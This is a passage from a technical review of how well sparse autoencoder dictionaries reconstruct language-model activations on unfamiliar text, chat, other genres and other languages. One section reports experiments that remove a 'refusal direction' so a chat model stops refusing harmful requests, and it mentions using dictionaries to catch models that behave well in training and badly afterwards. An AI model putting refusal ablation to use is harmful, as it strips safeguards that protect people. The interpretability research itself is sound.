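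The same effect is a problem for researchers who use ordinary autoencoders to detect unusual images, because they hope the autoencoder will reconstruct those images badly. These autoencoders squeeze the input through a narrow layer instead of using sparse features. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained them on nine of the ten digits in MNIST, a collection of handwritten numerals, and tested whether high reconstruction error could pick out the tenth. They scored this with AUROC, here the chance that a random image of the held-out digit has a higher error than a random image of a familiar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

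The ordinary autoencoder scored 0.677 on average across the ten possible held-out digits. For 7 and 9 it scored 0.542 and 0.537, barely better than guessing. For 1 it scored 0.131, so it usually reconstructed 1s better than the digits it had trained on, even though there were no 1s in its training data. The nine remaining digits may contain all the strokes needed to form the missing one. Overlaying a 4 and a 7, for example, gives a shape much like a 9. Such autoencoders do not simply copy every input, however, since one trained on all ten digits failed to reconstruct a picture of a shirt.

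Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which lowers the error on training examples and does nothing to raise it elsewhere. Their normalised autoencoder turns the error $\ell(x)$ into a probability density:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\ell(x)}{T}\right)$$

$T$ is a scaling constant, and $\Omega$ is the integral of the exponential over all possible images, which makes the total probability one. Lowering the error on one image now makes all the others less probable, so the training images can become more probable only if the error on other images is comparatively high. Each training step generates images that the autoencoder currently reconstructs well and raises their error, while lowering the error on real training images. With the same architecture, the average score rose to 0.955 and the score for 1s to 0.919.

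The loss used to train sparse autoencoders does not penalize accurate reconstruction of activations from outside the training corpus. The limit on active features restricts what they can reconstruct, but it applies equally to familiar and unfamiliar combinations of features.

A dictionary can also reconstruct familiar features at unfamiliar strengths. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved that a linear autoencoder reconstructs every point in its learned subspace with zero error, however far the point lies from the training data. They also describe a small ReLU network that was trained on points along a diagonal line and perfectly reconstructs points far beyond the end of that line. In a sparse autoencoder, a feature's strength also grows in proportion to the input once it has passed its threshold, so a dictionary with both $u$ and $v$ can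 reconstruct $300u + 400v$ as easily as $3u + 4v$.

Inputs that share little with the training data can produce either high or low error. Yoon and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on small colour photographs. Its error separated random noise from photographs with a perfect score of 1.0, but plain grey images scored 0.006 because they were easier to reconstruct than the photographs. In *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture*, Agarwala, Dees and Lowman (2022) gave random pixels to autoencoders trained on MNIST and got back shapes resembling written characters. The shapes changed with the random seed and the width of the narrow layer. By analogy, a sparse autoencoder may assign gibberish a plausible list of features that depends more on its training run than on the input.

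Recombination works only if the dictionary has separate directions for things that occurred together in training but now occur apart. If every mention of chemistry in the training corpus came in formal prose, always with 3 units of formal prose to 4 of chemistry, a dictionary could cover both with the single direction $(3u + 4v)/5$. The limit on active features encourages this, since it takes one feature instead of two. On a chatty post with 4 units of chemistry and no formal prose, the merged feature fires at 3.2 and leaves a squared error of 5.76 out of 16, a loss of 36%. The failures on held-out pairs that Barin-Pacela and colleagues found may have a similar cause.

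### What the error is made of

The two causes of failure produce different errors. If $v$ is missing, the error is a linear function of the activation, such as $4v$ when the activation contains 4 units of chemistry and $8v$ when it contains 8. If a threshold misfires, the error is not linear, because it grows with the strength of the feature up to the threshold and then drops abruptly. A linear regression from activations to errors can therefore roughly estimate how much of the error comes from missing directions.

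*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* applies such regressions to dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations from the Pile. On activations held out from the fit, the regression explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary. Regressions that predicted only the squared length of the error explained between 70% and 95% of its variance. The reconstructions in Gemma Scope were about 10% shorter than the activations, but this does not account for the result. If the regression were only correcting the length, its predictions would point in nearly the same direction as the activations, but the cosine between predictions and activations was around 0.5.

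The paper models the error as a sum of three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{missing}} f_i\,d_i + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x)$$

The sum covers features that the dictionary has not learned. $\text{Dense}(x)$ is the part of the activation that is not made up of sparse features, and $\text{Introduced}(x)$ covers errors in features that the dictionary has learned. A linear regression can also predict some of the dense part, so the predictable share of the error does not measure missing features alone. But that share shrinks as dictionaries get wider, as one would expect if they were learning some of the missing features.

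At a fixed L0, the part of the error that the regression could not predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers, across dictionaries that differed greatly in width. Wider dictionaries had lower error than narrower ones, but both reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger dictionary's error well, though less well as the difference in size grew. These dictionaries all learned from the same kind of text, so the comparison cannot show whether training on a different corpus would have reduced the error on the poorly reconstructed tokens.

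The nonlinear remainder seems to contain fewer unlearned features than the linear part of the error. New sparse autoencoders for each part left 59% of the variance unexplained in the nonlinear part and 54% in the linear part, and features from the nonlinear part scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are modest, and a simulation gives a better clue to what the remainder is. It used one autoencoder's reconstructions in place of activations, so that the true features were known, and added noise either before or after passing them through the autoencoder again. Noise added afterwards, which mimics the autoencoder's mistakes, appeared mainly in the nonlinear part (a correlation of 0.90).

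That suggests $\text{Introduced}(x)$ is the main component of the nonlinear part. But gradient pursuit left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, which is odd if it comes largely from encoder errors. Either most of it has another source, or gradient pursuit makes the same errors as the encoder.

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained specialised dictionaries for Gemma 2 on 195,000 medical exam questions and similar items, about 50 million tokens in all. On medical text, these explained about 15 to 20% more variance than the broad Gemma Scope dictionaries of matching size, and a linear regression predicted less of the specialised dictionaries' remaining error. The broad dictionaries had evidently left out linear structure that a dictionary of the same size could hold.

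This supports the missing-feature account, although Gemma Scope's broad training text presumably included some medicine. A dictionary has a fixed number of features, and training allocates them to whatever reduces the average error most, so a subject can lack features because it is rare in the training text as well as because it is absent. The uniform format that O'Neill and colleagues gave all the questions may also have helped the medical dictionaries.

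### Training a second dictionary on the error

If the error on new text contains features the dictionary lacks, a second sparse autoencoder should be able to learn them from it. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, using a dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B that they had trained on English educational web pages. They froze the dictionary, ran it on a new kind of text and trained a small second autoencoder to predict the error $x - \hat{x}$ from the same activations. Adding this prediction to $\hat{x}$ gives the combined reconstruction. The second autoencoder had 1,024 features, with about five active per token, and trained on a billion tokens of each kind of text. Its decoder had no constant offset, so it added nothing unless one of its features fired. Both dictionaries used BatchTopK in training and fixed thresholds in testing,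 so L0 could vary with the text.

| Text | L0, first dictionary | Explained variance, first dictionary | Explained variance, both | Share of unexplained variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English web pages | 50 | 0.719 | – | – |
| UN debates | 56 | 0.693 | 0.774 | 26% |
| Chemistry | 47 | 0.571 | 0.716 | 34% |
| Russian | 57 | 0.455 | 0.725 | 50% |
| Japanese | 58 | 0.348 | 0.695 | 53% |

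The first dictionary's results on new text match the different outcomes of the worked example. On chemistry, explained variance was much lower than on web pages and L0 fell slightly, as would happen if many directions had no close substitute. On UN debates, explained variance dropped only a little and L0 rose by six. On Russian and Japanese, explained variance was much lower and L0 rose. Explained variance is not strictly comparable between texts, but the second dictionary's gain over the first is measured on the same text.

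That gain was largest where the first dictionary had done worst. The model's predictions also improved on Russian, where the reported cross-entropy with reconstructions in place fell from 4.716 to 2.060. Llama Scope's dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B reconstructed Russian much better to begin with (0.657, against 0.672 on general text), and a second dictionary removed only about 16% of the unexplained variance there.

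Removing half of the unexplained variance on Russian does not alone prove that the missing features were specific to Russian, because a second dictionary might find something to learn in any error. The paper has no control in which the second autoencoder trains on the error from ordinary English. The closest comparison is in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, where a pair of autoencoders explained 46% of the linear part of a Gemma dictionary's error and 41% of the nonlinear part, without any deliberate change of text. The models and training set-ups differ, so one result cannot be subtracted from the other.

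The behaviour of the new features is better evidence. They hardly fired on English web pages, where L0 rose from 50 to at most 51 and explained variance stayed within 0.002 of its original value. If they only repaired general weaknesses of the first dictionary, they should have been active there too. This selectivity took a lot of training to develop, since second dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million tokens lowered explained variance on general text by up to 31%.

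The second autoencoder also has its own encoder, so it could in principle recover directions that the first dictionary had but failed to activate. If so, its features would largely duplicate old ones. Koriagin and colleagues found that the new features were less similar to existing features than those produced by other ways of extending the dictionary. For example, the three old features closest to a new feature for oxygen in chemical contexts responded to numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk.

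Allowing more new features to fire at once brought little further improvement. On UN debates, raising the second dictionary's training quota from 5 to 50 active features per token increased the combined L0 from 61 to 106, but explained variance rose only from 0.774 to 0.798. A few active features per token were enough to recover most of what the 1,024 extra features could recover on that text.

In the paper's fine-tuning experiments, retraining the whole first dictionary on Russian raised its explained variance on Russian to 0.829, with 50 active features. That is higher than its original score on English, so Russian activations are not inherently harder to describe with a few features. On English web pages, however, the retrained dictionary's explained variance fell from 0.719 to 0.517, and the number of active features rose from 50 to 66. After retraining on chemistry, explained variance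 on English was even lower, at 0.448, with 95 active features.

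## How much fidelity is lost on other genres, formats and chat text?

In early 2024, researchers evaluated GPT-2 small on two reading tests that use fiction, replacing its activations, one layer at a time, with reconstructions from a public set of sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were trained on 128-token stretches of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

In the first test, Lambada, the model supplies the last word of a short passage from a novel. Without any reconstruction, it got 26.6% of 1,000 passages right. Reconstructing an early layer hardly changed its accuracy, but reconstructing a late one lowered it appreciably. In the Children's Book Test, the model reads twenty sentences from a children's book and fills in a noun missing from the next sentence. Reconstructing an early layer reduced accuracy from 41.9% to about zero, while reconstructing a late one reduced it to roughly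 two thirds of its original value.

Some interpretability researchers took this as evidence that dictionaries break down as soon as text moves slightly off distribution. If so, dictionaries would be hard to use for detecting a model that behaves well in training and badly afterwards.

Neither test clearly supports that conclusion. The children's book passages are much longer than 128 tokens, and the same dictionaries reconstructed even web text badly beyond that length, especially in the early layers. The collapse may therefore come mostly from length rather than genre. For Lambada, the researchers had no matching accuracy score on web text. Reconstructions do some damage on any text, so without that score we can't tell how much of the damage on Lambada came from the change of genre.

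On the same Lambada passage, replacing activations with their reconstruction could lower the probability of the correct word at one layer and raise it at another. If some passages were hard for the dictionaries because the text was unfamiliar, one might expect the model to do worse on those passages whichever layer the researchers replaced. The results are only weak evidence that unfamiliar text was not the problem, because each layer has its own dictionary and a passage can be unusual at some layers only.

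### Two dictionaries, each tested on both kinds of text

A later experiment, from 2024, has a better design. A team trained two dictionaries on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot model from Alibaba, using text from the Pile for one and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations between people and chatbots, for the other. Both dictionaries used the ReLU rule, had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The team wrapped the Pile documents in the same chat markup as the conversations, so both dictionaries had been trained on text with that markup before testing.

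| Test text | Dictionary training corpus | L0 | Explained variance | Loss increase | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 81.16% | 0.390 | 96.18% |
| LMSYS | Pile | 75 | 75.42% | 0.502 | 95.07% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.81% | 0.280 | 97.11% |
| Pile | LMSYS | 71 | 74.15% | 0.616 | 93.66% |

Comparing two dictionaries on the same text is fairest because the activations and the unmodified model's loss are the same for both. On the conversations, the Pile dictionary explained about six percentage points less variance than the LMSYS dictionary, while on the Pile, the LMSYS dictionary explained about seven points less than the Pile dictionary. In each case, this left about a third more variance unexplained.

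The effect on predictions was less even. Using the dictionary trained on the other dataset made the loss increase 29% larger on the conversations but more than doubled it on the Pile. The gap on the Pile looks small in shares of loss recovered (97.11% against 93.66%) because the baseline for that measure, zeroing the activations, adds almost 10 to the loss. On Pile text, the Pile dictionary's reconstructions lowered the model's probability for the correct next token by about 24% on geometric average, and the LMSYS dictionary's lowered it by about 46%.

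On the conversations, the Pile dictionary had a higher L0 than the LMSYS dictionary (75 features per token versus 57), and its reconstructions were still worse. Explained variance alone understates the gap, because the Pile dictionary's reconstructions would presumably have been even worse if the team had tuned it to use only 57 features per token on the conversations.

Comparing a single dictionary's results across texts can overstate how much fidelity is lost because the text is unfamiliar. In the table, the Pile dictionary's loss increase rises by 0.222, from 0.280 on the Pile to 0.502 on the conversations. About half of that rise may reflect how hard the conversations are for any dictionary of this size, since even the dictionary trained on conversations has a loss increase of 0.390 there.

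These figures come from one training run per corpus and only 20 samples of 2,048 tokens per test text, without confidence intervals. Differences of about one point in explained variance could easily be noise. The six- and seven-point gaps are less likely to be noise, because they have the expected sign on both texts and L0 moved the same way.

### A test on the refusal direction

The same team then examined a direction that matters for safety. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. Removing the direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The usual estimate of this direction is the difference between the mean activation at the end of harmful instructions and the mean at the end of harmless ones:

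$$r = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid \text{harmless}]$$

The team calculated $r$ from 64 pairs of instructions. It then replaced every activation $x$ with its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and repeated the calculation to get a reconstructed direction $\hat{r}$. The dictionary's constant offset cancels in the subtraction, which leaves a sum over features:

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \big(\mathbb{E}[f_i \mid \text{harmful}] - \mathbb{E}[f_i \mid \text{harmless}]\big)\, d_i$$

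This test is easy in one respect, because any error that is the same on harmful and harmless instructions cancels, and random errors shrink in the averages. $\hat{r}$ can be far from $r$ only if the dictionary misses something that differs systematically between the two groups.

The Pile dictionary reconstructed $r$ much less accurately than the LMSYS dictionary, as measured by both the cosine between $r$ and $\hat{r}$ and the error relative to the length of $r$. The gap was largest when the team tried to reconstruct $r$ from a few features. The team ranked each dictionary's features by the differences in the formula above, kept the top few and refitted their strengths by regression. The Pile dictionary needed more than 32 features to reconstruct $r$ better than a single feature of the LMSYS dictionary did.

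The features also differed. The two LMSYS features that contributed most to $\hat{r}$ fired on the markup just after a harmful request, where the model is about to answer. The top Pile feature often fired at the end of the chatbot's replies, and the second fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile feature most closely aligned with $r$ fired on harmful words such as "bomb" anywhere in the request.

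To test whether this affects the model's behaviour, the team took the feature closest to $r$ in each dictionary and removed its direction from every activation while the model responded to 100 harmful instructions. Removing the LMSYS feature suppressed refusals slightly better than removing $r$ itself, while removing the Pile feature worked less well. A researcher with only the Pile dictionary could have found a feature related to harm, but it would have given them less control over refusal.

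A six-point gap in explained variance does not show whether the autoencoder has lost the refusal direction. That direction matters mainly at the end of a request, so losing it barely lowers a score averaged over all tokens.

The team thinks harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for any of the dictionary's 32,768 features to represent them, although text about harmful things is common there. A wider dictionary might have learned the missing feature from the same text, but the team did not test this. A dictionary trained only on the users' instructions, about 100 million tokens, reconstructed $r$ better than the Pile dictionary did.

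The team also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version before its developers trained it to chat. Those trained on LMSYS conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than a dictionary trained on the chat model with text from the Pile, so the training text mattered more than the model for this purpose.

### From base models to chat models

That finding helps explain how dictionaries can depend heavily on their training text and still often carry over from a base model to the chat model built from it. Most tests of this transfer change the model but keep the text much the same.

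In one such test, researchers used the Pile to train one dictionary on the middle layer of Mistral-7B and another on the same layer of its chat version. They also tested both on the Pile, leaving out the few activations with extreme norms.

| Model under test | Dictionary from | L0 | Explained variance | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |
| Chat | Base | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
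| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Base | Chat | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |

On the chat model, the base dictionary raised the loss by 0.02 more than the chat model's own dictionary did, so by that measure it transferred almost perfectly. But it used a quarter more features and explained eight percentage points less of the variance, so it missed parts of the activation that had little bearing on the next token. On the base model, the chat dictionary did clearly worse than the base model's own dictionary by every measure of fidelity, and it used fewer features.

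On the small Qwen model, the chat model's dictionary recovered 96.47% of the base model's loss, nearly the same as the base model's own dictionary (96.58%), but it used 44 features per token (L0) instead of 22.

Transfer between the base and chat versions failed outright on Google's first-generation Gemma 2B. The two versions' weights differ by an unusually large amount, which may explain the failure. Separate tests on fine-tuned models fit this explanation. Transfer worked poorly for a Gemma 2B fine-tuned on Python code but well for a Mistral-7B fine-tuned for mathematics, whose activations had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with those of the original model.

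Even in the models where transfer otherwise worked, the dictionaries poorly reconstructed activations with very large norms when these came from the other model. Such activations made up less than 1% of the total and mostly belonged to start-of-text markers and line breaks, but they distorted the average error and L0, and their errors spread to later tokens. For Mistral-7B, additional training on 5 million activations from the chat model fixed this, compared with the 800 million tokens used in the original training.

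Lieberum and colleagues found similar transfer in the larger Gemma 2 9B. They had the chat version write 1,024 replies, then reconstructed its activations with dictionaries trained on the base model and on the chat model. The base dictionaries raised the loss by almost as little as the chat dictionaries, but the gap in explained variance was wider. They suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly existing features fire and adds some new features that matter little for predicting the next token. A base dictionary would miss the new features, lowering explained variance without raising the loss much.

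Lieberum and colleagues trained their chat dictionaries on the same ordinary documents as the base dictionaries, with chat markup around each document, rather than on conversations. The narrow gap therefore shows that switching from the base model to the chat model does little damage, but it doesn't measure how much better a dictionary trained on real conversations would have done.

The loss increase can be a misleading measure of fidelity on user messages. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstructions from dictionaries trained on the base model sometimes made the chat model better at predicting these messages. Chat training rewards a model for good replies, not for predicting what users write, so the original chat model can predict user messages poorly. A reconstruction that leaves out some of what chat training added may improve the prediction while being less faithful to the model.

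The Mistral researchers had the chat model answer about 50 instructions and tested both dictionaries on the resulting chat text. Both reconstructed it less well than the Pile. The base dictionary still did about as well as the chat model's own, particularly in its effect on the loss, so their shared weakness came from the text they were both trained on.

### Separating the change of text from the change of model

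In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured the two changes one after the other. They trained TopK dictionaries at three depths in each model, using six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The training data was 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a general dataset of mostly web text. Each dictionary had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token.

Switching the test text from SlimPajama to LMSYS conversations, while keeping the base models, raised the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching from the base models to the chat models on those conversations added another 2 to 3%. Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models and on conversations did about 9% better than the transferred ones, even though they were trained on only a quarter as many tokens.

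In the Qwen2.5 models, neither change made much difference. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data. That would explain why base and chat models have similar activations, but it is less clear why it would help a dictionary trained on SlimPajama to reconstruct LMSYS conversations.

Base dictionaries might transfer simply because a chat model's activations are nearly the same as the base model's. To test this, Galichin and colleagues ran both models on identical SlimPajama text and kept only the tokens on which the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, between 13% and 17% of the total depending on depth. They then compared the reconstruction error with the distance between the two activations:

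$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert^2}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is, so the dictionary has captured some of what chat training changed. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. If the two activations have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length, so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to an error of 10%. That is fairly good for tokens chosen because the models disagreed on them.

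The features that fired on the two activations were also quite different, with an overlap (the number active on both, divided by the number active on either) between 0.1 and 0.5. Galichin and colleagues conclude that chat training mostly puts old features to new uses, which they call feature drift. If they are right, much of what looks new in a chat model is a recombination of old features, which a dictionary can handle. But some of the low overlap may arise because, when several features have similar directions, a small change in the activation can alter which of them make the top 100.

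They then returned to refusal, using the base dictionary for layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They approximated the refusal direction as closely as they could with the 64 features whose activations rose most on harmful instructions in the chat model. The approximation had a cosine of 0.51 with the true direction and missed 74% of its squared length, so the dictionary largely failed by the standard of reconstruction error.

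The approximation still worked, however, when Galichin and colleagues tested it in the chat model. Removing it from the model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as did removing the true direction. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time. A direction built in the same way from the base model's 64 most responsive features had a cosine of 0.34 and hardly ever caused a refusal. Only five features appeared in both sets.

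So a dictionary can reconstruct a direction badly and still contain enough of it to control the behaviour. The information about refusal was spread across 64 features, whereas a single feature had been enough with the LMSYS dictionary for the small Qwen model. Using 64 features may be fine for suppressing or inducing a behaviour, but it is far less useful for explaining the model's behaviour from a short list of active features.

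### Other kinds of text

Chat is the best-studied change of format. For other genres, Lieberum and colleagues measured the loss increase on each of several parts of the Pile, using dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The increase was smallest on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of computer-generated school problems, and largest on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. They comment only on these two extremes, not on code.

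They conjecture that Europarl did badly because the dictionaries' training text was mostly English, and that the mathematics did well because it is formulaic. The mathematics problems are computer-generated and were probably rare in that training text too, so rarity alone does not make text hard to reconstruct. Text with little variety may need only a few features, which the dictionaries may have learned from other text. The measure itself could also explain part of the ranking, because a moderate error may not change the prediction at all when the next token is nearly certain, as it is in much formulaic text.

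Two papers from 2026 compare scores on general text with scores on WikiText. Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, trained a BatchTopK dictionary for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The training text was 64% Pile, 35% LMSYS conversations and 1% data from a dataset used to study misaligned behaviour. They tested the dictionaries on 200 held-out samples of this blend and on 500 WikiText documents. The scores are averages over all layers.

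| Model | Test text | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Held-out blend | 68.9 | 77.6% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WikiText | 70.5 | 75.9% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Held-out blend | 64.6 | 86.8% | 99.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WikiText | 69.4 | 87.4% | 98.2% |

Explained variance fell by less than two points for Llama and rose slightly for Qwen. The effect on predictions was larger than would be expected from those changes. The share of loss the reconstructions failed to recover rose from 1.7% to 2.5% for Llama and doubled from 0.9% to 1.8% for Qwen.

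The doubling probably means that the reconstructions did more damage on WikiText, even though Qwen's explained variance went up and its L0 rose by about five. The shares have different denominators on the two texts, but the same loss increase would be twice as large a share only if the gap between the normal and ablated loss halved. If the ablated loss is about 12 and the normal loss is about 2 on the other text, the normal loss on WikiText would have to be about 7, which is far too high for a capable model on encyclopaedia articles.

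Upadhyaya and Sikdar label WikiText as out of distribution, but it is a mild case because the dictionaries were trained on the Pile, which includes a copy of English Wikipedia. The test shows that scores hold up when the mixture of text changes, but it is weaker evidence about genres that were missing from the mixture.

Cagnetta and Acevedo, who found nearly equal scores on the Pile and WikiText, tested five models from four families. On 300 samples from each corpus, explained variance stayed above 0.7 at every layer of every model and above 0.8 at most layers. They used the uncentred formula, which can make differences between texts look smaller. They did not measure the effect on the model's predictions, where Upadhyaya and Sikdar saw the clearer change.

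In these experiments, explained variance typically falls by five to seven points when a dictionary trained on general text is applied to chat, or the reverse, and by two points or less on encyclopaedia articles. The Qwen2.5 models are the main exception, as even chat made little difference. Subject matter can reduce explained variance more than format does. Koriagin and colleagues measured a 15-point drop on chemistry.

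The breadth of the training corpus also seems to matter. In the Qwen cross-evaluation, the dictionary trained on conversations did relatively more harm on the Pile than the Pile dictionary did on conversations. In another cross-evaluation, dictionaries trained on TinyStories, a corpus of simple synthetic children's stories, did poorly on every other kind of text. Dictionaries trained on three different web corpora did reasonably well on one another's text, but their squared errors and loss increases were still two to three times as high there as on their own. This gap is larger than the near-equal scores on the Pile and WikiText would suggest.

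## Do dictionaries trained on English cover other languages?

A feature learned from English text can fire on the matching passage in Japanese even if the dictionary reconstructs the rest of the Japanese activation poorly. Whether English-trained features respond to other languages is therefore a separate question from how well the dictionary reconstructs activations in those languages, and much of the published evidence covers only the feature responses.

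The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet and reported in 2024. The feature fired on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the researchers had trained the dictionary on text alone. This is good evidence that the model uses one direction for the bridge in all these inputs and that the dictionary contains it, but it doesn't show how accurately the dictionary reconstructs the activations. The activations for a photograph presumably also hold colours, shapes and positions, and the bridge feature would fire just as strongly if the reconstruction lost all of them.

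Some features respond to one particular language, even when that language is rare in the dictionary's training corpus. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) studied dictionaries for Llama-3.2-1B that EleutherAI had trained on a web corpus mainly in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They looked for features that fired on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples, and that fired less than half as often in any other language. They found 540 such features across 15 languages and 16 layers. One responded to the Thai word for Thailand, and two Korean features responded to the history of King Sejong and the Hangul alphabet. The researchers could identify a text's language by counting how often these features fired, almost as accurately as fastText, a standard language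 classifier.

However, 540 features come to only about two per language per layer. Two features that indicate Thai are enough to identify the language but far too few to reconstruct the activations of a Thai sentence. The strict filter excludes rarer features, so the dictionaries may contain more features for Thai than this count suggests. Some features also match their language only loosely. For example, one that passed the test for Japanese fired strongly on parts of Bulgarian words, as one would expect if it were substituting for a direction missing from the dictionary.

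### Why partial coverage is the likeliest result

Suppose that the activation for a German token is a sum of three parts:

$$x = \mu_{\text{German}} + s + r$$

Here $\mu_{\text{German}}$ is an offset common to all German tokens, $s$ is what the token shares with its English translation (such as topic, tense and number), and $r$ is what is specific to German words and grammar. A dictionary trained on English should reconstruct $s$ well, but it may have few directions for $\mu_{\text{German}}$ and $r$.

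There is good evidence that the shared part exists. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained two dictionaries on 250 million tokens of the Pile, which is mostly English. One was for the middle layer of Llama-3-8B and the other for the same layer of Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They then trained simple classifiers to predict grammatical properties, such as gender or tense, from the activations in each language, and estimated how much each dictionary feature contributed to the classifiers' predictions.

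The researchers kept the 32 most influential features for each language and property. Up to half of these were the same across languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. Removing every feature that was influential in at least two languages lowered the average accuracy of the Llama classifiers to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%.

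This method may overstate how much the languages share. If Turkish had its own direction for the plural, a dictionary trained mostly on English would probably lack a feature for it, so the direction could not appear among the influential features. But the Tiny Aya results below show that dictionaries trained on many languages also consist mainly of shared features, so this bias probably does not explain all of the overlap.

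As for the offset, *Multilingual Steering by Design* cites a study of XLM-R, an earlier multilingual model, in which languages occupied roughly parallel subspaces separated by fixed vectors. If a dictionary lacks such a vector, the effect on explained variance is odd. The missing offset is the same on every German token, so it adds nothing to the variance of German activations, but it adds its full squared length to every error:

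$$\text{EV}_{\text{German}} = 1 - \frac{E_0 + \lVert m \rVert^2}{V}$$

In this formula, $m$ is the average error vector on German, $E_0$ is the variance of the errors around that average, and $V$ is the variance of the German activations. With $V = 50$, $E_0 = 10$ and $m = 0$, the dictionary explains 80% of the variance. If $\lVert m \rVert^2 = 15$ instead, it explains only 50%, even though it distinguishes German tokens from each other exactly as well as before. A single extra feature that fired on every German token would bring the score back to 80%.

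A low score on a new language can mean that the dictionary fails to capture the content of the sentences, or only that it misses a constant shared by all tokens in that language. Koriagin and colleagues' second dictionary for Russian removed half of the unexplained variance with only about five active features per token, which is consistent with a partly constant error. Subtracting the average error for each language before computing the score would show how large the constant part is.

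Coverage should also change with depth. Andrylie and colleagues found that features shared by at least nine of their 15 languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers, while features specific to one language were mostly in the middle and late layers. So an English dictionary for a middle layer should cover other languages better than one for a late layer. Testing this requires fidelity scores by language at several depths, but Brinkmann and colleagues trained their dictionaries only at the middle layer.

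### Fidelity figures by language

Brinkmann and colleagues also measured how much of the loss their Llama dictionary recovered in nine languages. They tested on text from mC4, a multilingual collection of web pages, and used zeroed activations as the baseline.

| Language | Script | Loss recovered | Loss not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | Latin | 92.85% | 7.2% |
| English | Latin | 92.57% | 7.4% |
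| Indonesian | Latin | 92.05% | 8.0% |
| German | Latin | 90.26% | 9.7% |
| Dutch | Latin | 90.04% | 10.0% |
| Japanese | Japanese | 87.59% | 12.4% |
| Finnish | Latin | 85.82% | 14.2% |
| Turkish | Latin | 85.22% | 14.8% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 81.22% | 18.8% |

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the dictionary reconstructs other languages effectively. That is fair for French and Indonesian, which score about the same as English, but the unrecovered share is twice as large in Turkish as in English, and two and a half times as large in Chinese.

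The zero baseline can distort comparisons between languages, but it is unlikely to explain the Chinese result. The same loss increase could produce both shares only if the gap between the untouched and ablated losses were two fifths as large in Chinese as in English, which would mean the model could barely predict Chinese.

The table is weaker evidence about languages absent from the dictionary's training data. The Pile includes Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, so the dictionary had probably trained on some French, German, Dutch and Finnish. But exposure through Europarl does not explain the ranking, because Indonesian, which is not a language of the European Parliament, scored higher than German, Dutch and Finnish.

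The gaps were far larger for Koriagin and colleagues' dictionary, which was trained on English educational web pages and explained less than half of the variance on Russian and Japanese. Yet Llama Scope's dictionary did almost as well on Russian as on general text. Several things could explain the difference. Educational pages may contain less stray foreign text than a broad web corpus, the models differ, and a missing offset affects explained variance in a way that it may not affect the loss. We therefore can't predict how well a dictionary will do on Russian just from knowing that its training corpus was mostly English.

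### Published dictionaries

Most researchers use dictionaries that someone else has trained, and often know only vaguely which languages were in the training text. Gemma Scope's training text was mainly English. *Multilingual Steering by Design* describes Llama Scope's as skewed towards English. The technical report *Qwen-Scope* (2026) states that its dictionaries were trained on the developers' in-house pretraining data, but does not list the languages.

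The Qwen dictionaries have features for Chinese. When a Qwen3 model drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt, the developers found a strongly active Chinese-language feature, and suppressing it kept the answer in English. Another feature pushed a story in modern Chinese towards a classical style. These results show that features respond to a language and influence it, but they don't include the reconstruction error on Chinese text.

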